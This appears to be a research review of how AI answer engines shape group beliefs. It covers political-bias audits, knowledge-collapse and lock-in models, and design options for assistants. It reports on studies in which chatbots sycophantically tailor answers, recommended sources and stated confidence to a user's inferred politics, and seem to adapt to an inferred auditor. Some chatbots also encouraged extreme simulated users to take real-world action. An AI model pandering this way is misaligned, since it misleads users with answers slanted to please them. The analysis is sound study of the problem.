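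Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, varied only who was asking. In April 2026, they gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, multiple-choice questions from three standard tests of political views. Some prompts contained only the question, while others began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

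Researchers compared each model's answers with Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the 500 survey questions on which the two parties differed most. For 30 of these questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| What the asker said | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', range across models | Model thought the asker wanted the Democrats' answer |
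|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models leaned left when the asker said nothing about themselves, and right when the asker was a conservative Republican. Answers changed much less when the asker was a progressive Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel put the shift to the right at eight times the shift to the left. On the simpler measure in the table, answers moved 28 to 62 percentage points to the right and 10 to 17 to the left. Some of this difference is because answers already on the left have little room to move further left.

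### What this means for claims of a fixed slant

An audit usually gives a model a single score. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this score depends partly on who the model infers is asking. When they asked models to describe the person behind a plain test question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. If a model adapts to the user and infers that such a person wants a left-leaning answer, some of the apparent slant that reports treat as the model's politics is sycophancy toward the tester.

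A test's questions can also affect the score. By one count, the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, has 36 statements that a right-winger would agree with and 20 that a left-winger would. A model that tends to agree with everything would therefore score somewhat to the right.

A left-leaning score is therefore a poor guide to what a Republican will read. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are progressive Democrats, half are conservative Republicans, and all of them tell it so. Based on the table, between 50% and 68% of the answers they get would be closer to Democrats' views, compared with 70% to 77% in an ordinary audit. The overall lean would shrink even though the two groups would get very different answers.

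But even outside tests, a person who reveals nothing about their politics will probably get an answer with roughly the slant that audits report. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried introducing the asker as an ordinary American, as a student with civics homework and as a retiree. The student got almost the same answers as a person who said nothing. Answers to the other two moved slightly to the right, less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. If the left lean came mainly from tailoring answers to an academic, these introductions should have reduced it much more.

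The design may also exaggerate how much models adapt to users. A model could treat "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this is probably part of the effect. The models had to pick one option, so they couldn't set out both sides. Few people state their party before asking about taxes, although a chatbot with memory might have stored it from an earlier conversation.

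### What a longer conversation reveals

People can also show their politics by arguing. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT and Grok responded to this in January and February 2026. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in confrontational, curious and sympathetic versions. The characters talked about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology, and the researchers repeated each setup 100 times.

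The researchers looked for tailoring in three ways: which news sources the chatbot recommended, how far it came to agree with the character, and how confident it sounded about identical factual claims. The characters had instructions to persuade the chatbot, and they ended the conversation with the word GOODDRAGON if they thought they had succeeded or BADDRAGON if they thought they never would. The researchers used these words as one record of agreement.

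*AI Pandering* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and sometimes encouraged the user to take real-world action. The tailoring appeared quickly and was strongest with extreme and confrontational characters.

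The 60% to 90% figure is the least informative of these results. A chatbot should accept some of the characters' views, such as the centrist's belief that vaccines are broadly safe, no matter who holds them. The characters also kept arguing until they thought they had won or had no chance, which few real users do, and the codeword recorded a language model's opinion of whether it had been persuasive. The differences in sources and confidence are stronger evidence because they come from comparing what the same chatbot told people on different sides. Different levels of confidence in the same facts are more worrying than different sources, since a single answer should do most to bring people together when the facts are shared.

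### Answers can be moderate and tailored at once

The claims that chatbots moderate their users and that they pander to them seem to conflict. The table compares the studies behind them.

| Study | Who was asking | Models | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-Murdoch | Simulated users, half with opinions from a survey | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok | A discussion | Replies closer to the center than many users |
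| Törnberg and Schimmel | A user who stated a party or nothing | Six models from five developers | One question | Answers moved toward the stated party |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Simulated users who argued their side | ChatGPT, Grok | Several turns, until the user won or gave up | Replies moved toward the user |

The choice of models probably explains little of the difference between the moderating and the tailoring results from early 2026, since ChatGPT and Grok appear in both. The studies mainly differ in what they compare. Burn-Murdoch compared the chatbot's position with the user's, while the other researchers compared what the chatbot said to different users or looked at how its position changed.

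An answer can be both moderate and tailored to the user's beliefs. In the averaging model, β is how many points the answer's position rises for each point of prior belief. At β = 0 everyone gets the same answer, and at β = 1 answers differ between users exactly as much as their beliefs do. Any value in between gives answers that are both moderate and tailored. With β = 0.6, opponents of the congestion charge at 2.5 would get an answer at 3.5, and supporters at 7.5 would get one at 6.5. Each side's answer would be closer to the middle than its own view is, but also closer to that view than the other side's answer is.

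Törnberg and Schimmel's results allow a very rough estimate of β. If answers had followed the stated party completely, the share of answers closer to Democrats would have differed by 100 percentage points between the two groups of users. It actually differed by 42 to 79 points, which suggests a β of about 0.4 to 0.8 for users who state their party. The estimate from people's own Google queries about caffeine was only 0.2 to 0.3.

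| How answers follow the user | β | New standard deviation, starting from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 0 | 2.0 |
| Differences from the wording of queries | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| User states a party | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Answers fully match each user | 1 | 2.5 |
| Answers are more extreme than the user | 1.5 | 2.8 |

These figures again assume that everyone gives the answer a weight of 0.2. Tailoring of the size that Törnberg and Schimmel found would cancel more than half of the convergence, but it would not drive the two camps apart. That would happen only if the answers were more extreme than the users. The chatbots that encouraged real-world action may have come close to this with the most extreme characters. But neither study placed users and answers on the same scale, so β in a long argument is unknown.

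The pull toward a common position is therefore probably strongest for an AI summary, which a person may get by typing a few neutral words. It should be weaker in a long conversation, because the user has had more chances to reveal a view. The debates about GPS tracking roughly followed this pattern. GPT-4o started on the opposite side from each participant and ended up close to neutral.

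## Models of what a shared source does to a group's accuracy

Many people may come to agree because they got the same answer to a neutral query. Whether this does harm depends partly on how often the answer is right, and also on whether the accuracy that matters is each person's or the group's. A shared source can make each person more likely to be right while making the group more likely to be wrong.

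### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the classic result in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under these conditions, a correct majority becomes more likely as the group grows, and its probability approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

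If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the number of correct votes averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer people are right. That is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose some of them copy a source that is right 80% of the time, while the rest still judge for themselves.

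| People who copy the source | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 62% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 87% |
| 30 | 66% | 81% |
| All 101 | 80% | 80% |

With 20 copiers, if the source is right, the majority is right as long as at least 31 of the other 81 people are, which is almost always the case. If the source is wrong, at least 51 of the 81 must be right to outvote the copiers, which happens about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right about 87% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.33). With 30 copiers, the others can hardly ever outvote them when the source is wrong, so fewer than a third of the voters in effect decide the result. Theorists call such a source an opinion leader, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes it as a standard way to add dependence between voters to Condorcet's model.

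The same thing can happen with numerical estimates. Suppose a congestion charge would cut traffic by 15%, and residents' guesses average 16% with a standard deviation of 10 points. They all read an answer that gives 19% and move a fifth of the way toward it. A typical resident's error falls from about 10 points to 8, but the error of the group's average rises from 1 point to 1.6. This happens because the residents' original errors mostly canceled out, while the answer pulls every estimate toward the same wrong number.

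Copying the source is sometimes better for the group too. If independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 15 or fewer is less accurate than the source. On a misleading question that each judge gets right only 45% of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent judges is right 16% of the time.

In many cases the group doesn't vote. If 101 travelers want to know whether melatonin helps with jet lag, each acts on their own answer. The shared source raises the expected number who are right from about 61 to 81, though one time in five they are all wrong. This matters little for jet lag, but it could matter a lot if a whole town followed the same bad advice in a flood.

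### People never judged independently

Real voters don't meet Condorcet's conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even people who vote in secret and never talk to one another usually share evidence, concepts and circumstances, so their errors are correlated. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in a courtroom and members of many expert panels all see the same body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help.

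The effect of an answer engine should therefore be compared with that of newspapers, search rankings and acquaintances. Suppose each of the 101 people had always copied one newspaper, and every newspaper was right 70% of the time. If they all read the same newspaper, the majority was also right 70% of the time, and switching to an AI that is right 80% of the time is a clear improvement. With three independent newspapers of equal circulation, the majority was right 78% of the time, so the AI is still slightly better. With five such newspapers, the majority was right 84% of the time, so switching to the AI makes the majority less accurate even though each reader becomes more accurate.

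Correlations between errors give a rough idea of how many independent sources a real crowd is worth. If people's errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of r, then

error variance of the average of n people = error variance of one person × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

As n grows, the last term disappears and r remains, so a very large crowd is only as good as 1/r independent people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a typical range for r of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which makes even a huge crowd of them worth about three to ten independent people.

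Using several chatbots may not restore much independence. Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the shared outcome raises the correlation. Two forecasters who picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of about 0.75 if half the outcomes were yes. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models share mistaken ideas, and it is comparable with the human range only if researchers measured both in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate was higher for more accurate models, so a second chatbot's opinion may become less useful as chatbots improve.

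### The value of temporary disagreement

In Condorcet's model, people vote once. Researchers also decide what to investigate next, and if they agree too early, they may stop collecting the evidence that would have corrected them.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) gives an example of four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Their initial estimates of the probability that it is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favor it test it, and by bad luck both get slightly unfavorable results. If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is worth testing, so the group never learns that it is better. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been 0.56 and she would have tested the treatment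 again.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups in which each person saw only two neighbors' results found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. Groups with one member connected to everyone, the closest of these arrangements to an answer engine, were in between on both accuracy and speed.

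Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that sparse communication is an advantage only on hard problems. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. When they raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, sparsely and densely connected groups differed by only about 2 percentage points, and at 53% the difference disappeared. Larger groups and more data also shrank the difference. They conclude that advising researchers to communicate less is a bad idea in general, but that a period of disagreement helps in many models. The disagreement has to end eventually, though, and Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps researchers divided can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

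The danger Zollman describes is greatest when the people who ask the questions also produce the evidence, as scientists do. Most people who use an answer engine don't produce evidence. Someone who reads about a treatment doesn't run a trial of it, and new evidence continues to arrive whatever that person believes.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Knowledge can also narrow because people stop looking for what is unusual. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. To illustrate this, Peterson repeatedly had two small language models list languages. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although about as many people use sign languages as speak Italian.

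The model represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to learn something traditionally, learn through AI, or do nothing. Traditional learning draws an item from the whole distribution. AI is cheaper but draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out more than two-fifths of the distribution. Public knowledge is an estimate of the distribution based on the 100 most recently learned items.

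People in the model get a larger reward when an item brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so neglected ideas in the tails become more valuable. They can't foresee that value and only gradually learn from earlier rounds which method brings larger rewards. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public knowledge covers the full range of what there is to know.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Peterson describes the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times as far from the truth as the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

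The result depends on three assumptions that could easily be different in practice:

- When the AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the average, it did little harm.
- When people learned quickly which method paid better, they went back to the tails and prevented much of the damage.
- Without new generations, public knowledge lost some of its tails but then stayed stable, so there was no progressive collapse.

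Peterson also sets a high standard by comparing AI with archival research and with reading a whole book. Browsing records suggest that without an AI summary, people would usually open one of the top few links or no page at all. Someone who would never have visited the archive doesn't lose the rare ideas in the tails of the distribution by reading a summary, and may find an idea that the first link left out. The model fits journalists, scholars and others whose work informs everyone else.

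*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes how this could happen without any AI-written text. A journalist writing about the best film of all time might ask ChatGPT for a list, then write the article unaided. An AI-writing detector would not flag the article, but it would still add another copy of the model's answer to the web, where answer engines may retrieve it. *RAG Collapse* notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

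### The lock-in hypothesis

People may also mistake their own views, repeated back to them by a model, for new evidence. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn them again. They call the result lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy measurements of it, and someone who relied on these alone would eventually get it right. People also tell the AI their current estimate and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back. Everyone treats the result as independent evidence, but it includes their own earlier reports, so they count the same measurements twice. They then report more confidence, which the AI includes in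 the next result it sends them.

On each trip around the loop, the recycled confidence is multiplied by

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

Trust here is the fraction of the other's stated confidence that one accepts, so 1 means accepting all of it. If the product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually correct any error. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially. New measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect, and the group stays where its early measurements put it. With 100 people and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is exactly 1.

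This formula makes lock-in seem certain for a chatbot with a million users because it has the AI add up everyone's confidence. If the AI instead averaged the 100 people's reports, trusting each at 0.01, the product would equal each person's trust in the AI and stay below 1 as long as people trusted the AI less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person probably falls as a group grows. Their theorem establishes only that the locked-in estimate is not exactly right. If the early measurements are independent and unbiased, as the model assumes, their average is likely to be close to the truth, so a large error would need another cause, such as a shared bias.

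A simulation with language models produced more dramatic results. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. On each of the four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

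The shift to an extreme must come from how the model summarizes opinions or responds to summaries, because an authority that simply reported the average would have drawn a group with balanced opinions toward the middle. One model played every part, so its own tendencies could be the reason. The simulated people also received no new evidence, and the researchers told them to consult the authority every round.

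The real-world evidence is the WildChat record, in which the variety of value-related concepts in users' messages turned downward after three model updates. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden change of slope on the date of an update suggests that the update caused it. However, an update can affect what people ask in many ways, such as by making the model better at certain tasks. To support lock-in specifically, researchers would need to show that the model had learned particular beliefs from users and that later users adopted them. Qiu and colleagues also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people.

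### Economic models from 2026

Two economic models published in 2026 define the conditions for harm more precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues measure harm by the "learning gap", the distance between the belief a population settles on and the average of everyone's original private information. Even without AI, the gap is usually above zero, because people in a large, close-knit majority hear one another's views repeatedly and give them too much weight.

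An AI trained on the population's beliefs can correct this imbalance or make it worse. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, it makes up 67% of the population, and the AI always widens the gap when more than 80% of its training weight comes from the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues analyze the case where people rely on the AI only a little, and find that giving the minority extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

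How quickly the AI updates also matters. Developers can't know exactly how segregated a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would reduce the gap across a range of conditions. Such weights exist when the AI updates slowly, but there are essentially none above a certain speed, because the AI keeps retraining on beliefs it has just influenced. However, the range in the proof includes extreme segregation. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, it includes societies where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups.

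They also find that people always learn better with several specialized AIs than with none, but that replacing those AIs with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. Much of this follows from assuming that each specialized AI learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that this group also relies on it most. In reality, it is often unclear which group is informed.

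No new information arrives in that model after the start, so it can't show whether people stop looking for any. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) addresses this question. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as when one plans to retire. A person who studies investing learns about both and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. An AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to study. Each person makes better decisions in the short term, but the shared knowledge stops growing and eventually shrinks.

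If people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears in the long run. Beyond some point, then, more accurate personal advice leaves society worse off. Better pooling of the general knowledge people have produced always helps in this model, because it makes each person's own study more worthwhile. An answer engine pools general knowledge when someone asks how bonds work and gives personal advice when someone asks which ones to buy.

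The crucial assumption is how sharply people cut their effort. As partial evidence for the model, Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Kallel also argues that collapse is not guaranteed. The decline shows that people share less on that site, but they may still be learning as much as before, or publishing what they learn elsewhere.

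People can also notice when advice fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on Rogers' paradox, in which a population whose members can copy each other may end up no better off. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, but the more people copy, the fewer keep track of a changing world. Collins and colleagues found that the paradox also holds for AI, unless people override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. This works for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, but a reader may never notice that an answer about the causes of a war is wrong.

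### Agreement about facts and agreement about values

All these models assume that the questions a group considers have correct answers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a jury theorem applies only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect, and it is controversial whether this is true of values. So if people's values converge, it may be impossible to say whether the group has become more or less accurate.

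Agreement about facts can make disagreement about values more productive. When the two sides in a debate over a congestion charge have their own traffic figures, they argue about the figures. Once they share estimates of how the charge would affect traffic and what a nurse on night shifts would pay, they can discuss whether to exempt night workers, which they can settle by negotiation. This works only if the shared answer includes the facts each side considers important, since an accurate answer can still mislead by leaving some out.

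### What would decide between the models

The pessimistic and optimistic models differ mainly in the values they assume for a few quantities, most of which researchers could measure.

| Quantity | A shared source is more likely to harm the group if | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answers | They are little better than what people would otherwise have found | Test AI answers and ordinary searches on the same questions |
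| Share of people who adopt an answer unchecked | It is large enough that the others can't outvote them | Record each person's belief before and after, including the size of each change |
| Correlation of errors | It is higher than among the sources people used before | Compare the wrong answers people give with and without AI |
| Effort to find new information | It falls sharply as answers improve | Track original research, reporting and public contributions |
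| Recycling | Much of what the AI learns or retrieves repeats its earlier answers | Trace claims from AI answers into later web pages and training data |
| Correction | Errors stay hidden or spread faster than corrections | Time how long known errors last in answers and in beliefs |

A source's accuracy matters only on the questions where people rely on it. A system that is right 95% of the time overall could still do harm if people already know the answers to the easy questions and copy it mostly on the hard ones.

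Spiro made one of the few attempts to detect copying in a real crowd, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward those that AI models later gave for the same questions. But they also moved toward the actual outcomes, and once Spiro accounted for this, the remaining movement toward the AI forecasts was 2.3% of the distance, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with ones from early February 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on a chatbot for long.

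The crowd in that study was also much more accurate than the three now-old AI models, so its members had little reason to copy them. Spiro also found that the crowd's errors before ChatGPT varied across topics in a similar way to the models' errors, although this comparison covers only five topics. If the models learned those biases from people, a person and a chatbot making the same mistake does not by itself show that the person copied it. Researchers would have to randomize who sees the AI's answer and measure the accuracy of both the individuals and the group's combined judgment.

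## What the evidence implies for the design of assistants

Developers of an answer engine can decide how much an answer covers and how closely it follows the user's own view. They can also change how confident it sounds, which probably affects how much weight people give it. Each choice has drawbacks, and researchers have tested some choices much better than others.

### Broader results and broader answers

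Leung and Urminsky showed that people search narrowly, then ran six studies of possible remedies. Two relied on users to correct themselves, and the other four changed the system without telling them. The table covers five of the six studies.

| Study | People | What changed | Beliefs afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 130 | A second search | Correlation with initial belief of 0.73, compared with 0.58 after one search |
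| 7 | 431 | Thinking about the opposite query before searching | Gap of 0.87 points between people with opposite queries, compared with 1.67 |
| 8b | 770 | Balanced results in place of results for the user's own query | Average of 3.88, compared with 3.28 |
| 9a | 193 | Results for the user's query, alternating with results for a broad one | Average of 4.72, compared with 4.22 |
| 9b | 793 | A chatbot answer that covered pros and cons | Average of 3.98, compared with 3.40 |

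In Study 6, people looked up caffeine with their own query, and half of them then searched again. Initial and final beliefs were more strongly correlated among those who searched again, though the difference could be due to chance. If the second search had broadened their views, the correlation would have been weaker. A study of this size could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

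Study 7 assigned people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some of them first had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query, and this cut the gap between the two groups by almost half. This is the best evidence in the set because it shows people who got opposite results ending up closer together. However, the prompt would interrupt people before every search, and many would probably learn to click past it.

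Changing the system avoids that drawback. In Study 8a, 333 people typed a query about caffeine and saw results for that query, for benefits, for risks or for both. Those who saw both ended up between the benefits group and the risks group. Studies 8b and 9b asked how thinking abilities change with age, a topic then in the news because of criticism of President Biden's age. In 9b, one version of a ChatGPT-based chatbot used a prompt asking for the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other used a prompt asking for a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both limited answers to about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer became 0.58 points more positive about aging, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

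People did not rate the broader material as significantly less useful or relevant in any of the four studies. The sample in Study 9b was large enough to rule out a drop of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

However, a change in the average does not show that beliefs became more accurate. An answer that lists pros and cons will tend to pull people toward the middle of the scale wherever the truth lies, and 3.98 is almost exactly the middle if the scale ran from 1 to 7, as in the paper's other studies. To test accuracy, researchers would need questions with known answers. The change also does not show that people relied less on what they already believed. Optimists and pessimists about aging may all have moved up by half a point, leaving them as far apart as before. To test this, researchers would have to measure beliefs before and after and compare the slopes, as Leung and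 Urminsky did in Study 4.

### Rewriting one-sided questions

A system could also replace a one-sided query with a neutral one before it retrieves anything. The closest test of this is the shared query in Study 4, which, by the earlier estimate, restored the 20% to 30% of convergence that people's own wording had undone. Most queries would not need rewriting. Leung and Urminsky found that only 26% of the 73 most common caffeine searches on Google leaned one way.

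Some one-sided queries are simply precise. A pregnant woman who asks about the risks of caffeine doesn't need a paragraph on alertness, and a system that swaps her question for a broader one gives her a worse answer. Study 9a suggests a compromise, because it kept half of the results for the user's own query and added broader ones. An assistant could similarly answer the question as asked, then add a sentence or two on the other side. But the evidence for this compromise is weaker, with only 193 people and a p-value of 0.036.

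When a question rests on a false premise, broadening the search doesn't help, and the answer has to correct the mistake. For example, someone might ask why a town's congestion charge failed when it hasn't started yet. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave.

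### Covering the range of reasonable views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term Overton pluralism for answers that present every reasonable position. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views the public considers acceptable at a given time. The paper distinguishes it from steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request, and from distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot could give each user a single view, so the variety would exist only across users. Overton pluralism puts the variety into each person's answer, so it is the version that bears on whether a single answer narrows or broadens what people believe.

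*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for it. Both compare the positions in the model's answer with a reference set, meaning the positions that people actually support or regard as defensible:

coverage = positions in both sets ÷ positions in the reference set

validity = positions in both sets ÷ positions in the answer

Suppose residents hold five defensible positions on the congestion charge. Some want it as planned, some want an exemption for night workers, and some want to wait until there are more buses. Others reject it because of the cost, and others because its cameras would record every car. An answer describes the first two positions and the objection about cost, and adds a proposal to ban all cars, which no resident supports. It includes three of the five positions, so its coverage is 60%. Three of the four positions it describes are among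 those five, so its validity is 75%. Both measures are needed because a model could reach full coverage by listing every position it can generate, including ones nobody holds.

Benchmarks differ in where they get the viewpoints they compare an answer with. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent ones. OvertonBench measures how many viewpoints an answer represents, based on people's own judgments. PluralEval takes real discussions among many people, groups the individual opinions in them, and has a model check which groups of opinions an answer expresses. Neither measure depends on how much space each position gets, so an answer with four paragraphs for a proposal and one clause against it could score as well as an even one.

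Developers can train assistants to cover more viewpoints. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained for Overton pluralism did better than larger models that were only instructed to be pluralistic. The larger models also wrote substantially longer replies unless given a length limit.

Length matters because many people want one answer. In *The dilemma of the direct answer*, Potthast, Hagen and Stein describe the user's choice between convenience and diligence. A direct answer saves users the work of comparing sources, but an answer with five positions leaves them much of that work. Many people seem not to want it, since they often opened no page even when researchers hid Google's summaries. Study 9b showed no loss of perceived usefulness at about 250 words, but AI Overviews and spoken answers are usually much shorter. In a very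 short answer, each extra position leaves less room to explain the others.

### Less agreement and less personalization

Sycophancy gives each side an answer closer to its own view, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment it removed most of the convergence. In the averaging model, β measures how closely answers follow users' beliefs. It is estimated at about 0.6 for users who state their party, while ordinary query wording produces a β of about 0.25. If developers reduced β from the first value to the second, the divided town's standard deviation would end up at 2.1 instead of 2.3.

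A chatbot that stops tailoring its answers to users' views pulls them more strongly toward its own. In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, all six models leaned left when users revealed nothing about themselves. If developers removed the tailoring but left this default in place, conservatives would get the full slant that audits report. Developers therefore need to reduce the tailoring and the default slant together.

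A flattering tone is easier to remove than agreement on substance. According to Releasebot, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 29, 2026, to give shorter and less flattering replies to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. Updates like this one probably address the smaller part of the problem, because in the experiment on ranked-choice voting, a sycophantic tone affected attitudes less than the slant of the information did.

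Personalization can also be useful. The nurse who drives in for night shifts needs to know what the charge would cost her, and an assistant that remembers her job can tell her. Personalization causes trouble when her politics affect which facts the assistant includes or how certain they sound. These two uses of personal information are hard to separate completely, because a person's job, age and address are all clues to how they vote.

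### Asking for the user's view first

An assistant could ask people what they think and then use the reply to show them what they have missed. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested three ways to respond. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps environmental protection, then assigned them to a chatbot that gave one argument on each side, always disagreed, or always agreed. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, and each conversation lasted five to ten rounds. Afterward, participants discussed the topic with a member of the research team, who followed a script, disagreeing with them at first and gradually moving toward consensus.

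| | Balanced | Opposing | Reinforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| Changed their stance after the chatbot | 31% | 59% | 33% |
| Trust in the chatbot, seven-point scale | 5.49 | 4.56 | 5.17 |
| Turns that expressed agreement with the human partner | 39% | 31% | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed the most minds, but participants trusted it least. Some called it pushy, and two noticed that it switched sides when they did. Song and colleagues suggest that several chatbots, each with a fixed view, could present the opposing case without switching sides. Participants trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the one that agreed with everything, which is encouraging for developers who fear that users will dislike an assistant that agrees with them less.

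The evidence on changed opinions is weak. A third of the people whose chatbot agreed with them also changed their stance, so the measure probably picks up a lot of ordinary wavering, and the study had no group without a chatbot to measure this. The paper's summary table lists the opposing chatbot as significantly more effective than both the agreeing and balanced ones, but the text reports a significant difference only from the balanced one. That difference (p of about 0.03) would not have been significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to their other results.

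People can also change sides without the group converging. Participants started out about evenly split, so if similar numbers switch in each direction, the group stays as divided as before. Its members may still have broadened their views, since someone who has argued themselves out of a position has usually come across at least one good reason for the other side. Many of those who had the opposing chatbot praised its reasoning.

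Asking for the user's view first also carries a risk, because a sycophantic model can use that view to tailor its answer. Disclosure need not cancel the benefit, though. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the two sides moved closer together even though the opening message usually included the participant's leaning. A more cautious assistant would ask what the user needs the answer for, since someone choosing a treatment and someone writing a debate speech need different material even if they hold the same view.

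### Sources, disagreement and uncertainty

Links to sources let people check an answer, but few people open them, and in Sharma and colleagues' experiment they did not make people's questions less one-sided. A list of links therefore does little to broaden what people believe. If the sources disagree, the assistant has to describe the disagreement in the answer itself, for example by explaining that two trials found a benefit from a treatment and a larger one did not.

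This can also mislead, because a single dissenting page can look like half of a debate. An assistant has to judge how good and how independent its sources are, which leaves less of that judgment to the user. Releasebot reported that in November 2026 OpenAI began offering software developers versions of its models that search a dedicated index of medical evidence. People who use such a tool will probably read better evidence, selected by fewer people.

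Ideally, an assistant would sound surer when it is more likely to be right, so that people give those answers more weight. In the medical snippet experiment, people became about equally confident whether the snippet was right or wrong. If an assistant adds the same caution to everything, people will discount its good answers along with its bad ones. Statements of uncertainty may be needed most when the assistant has searched the web, since Huang and colleagues found fewer tentative words in those answers than in ones from memory.

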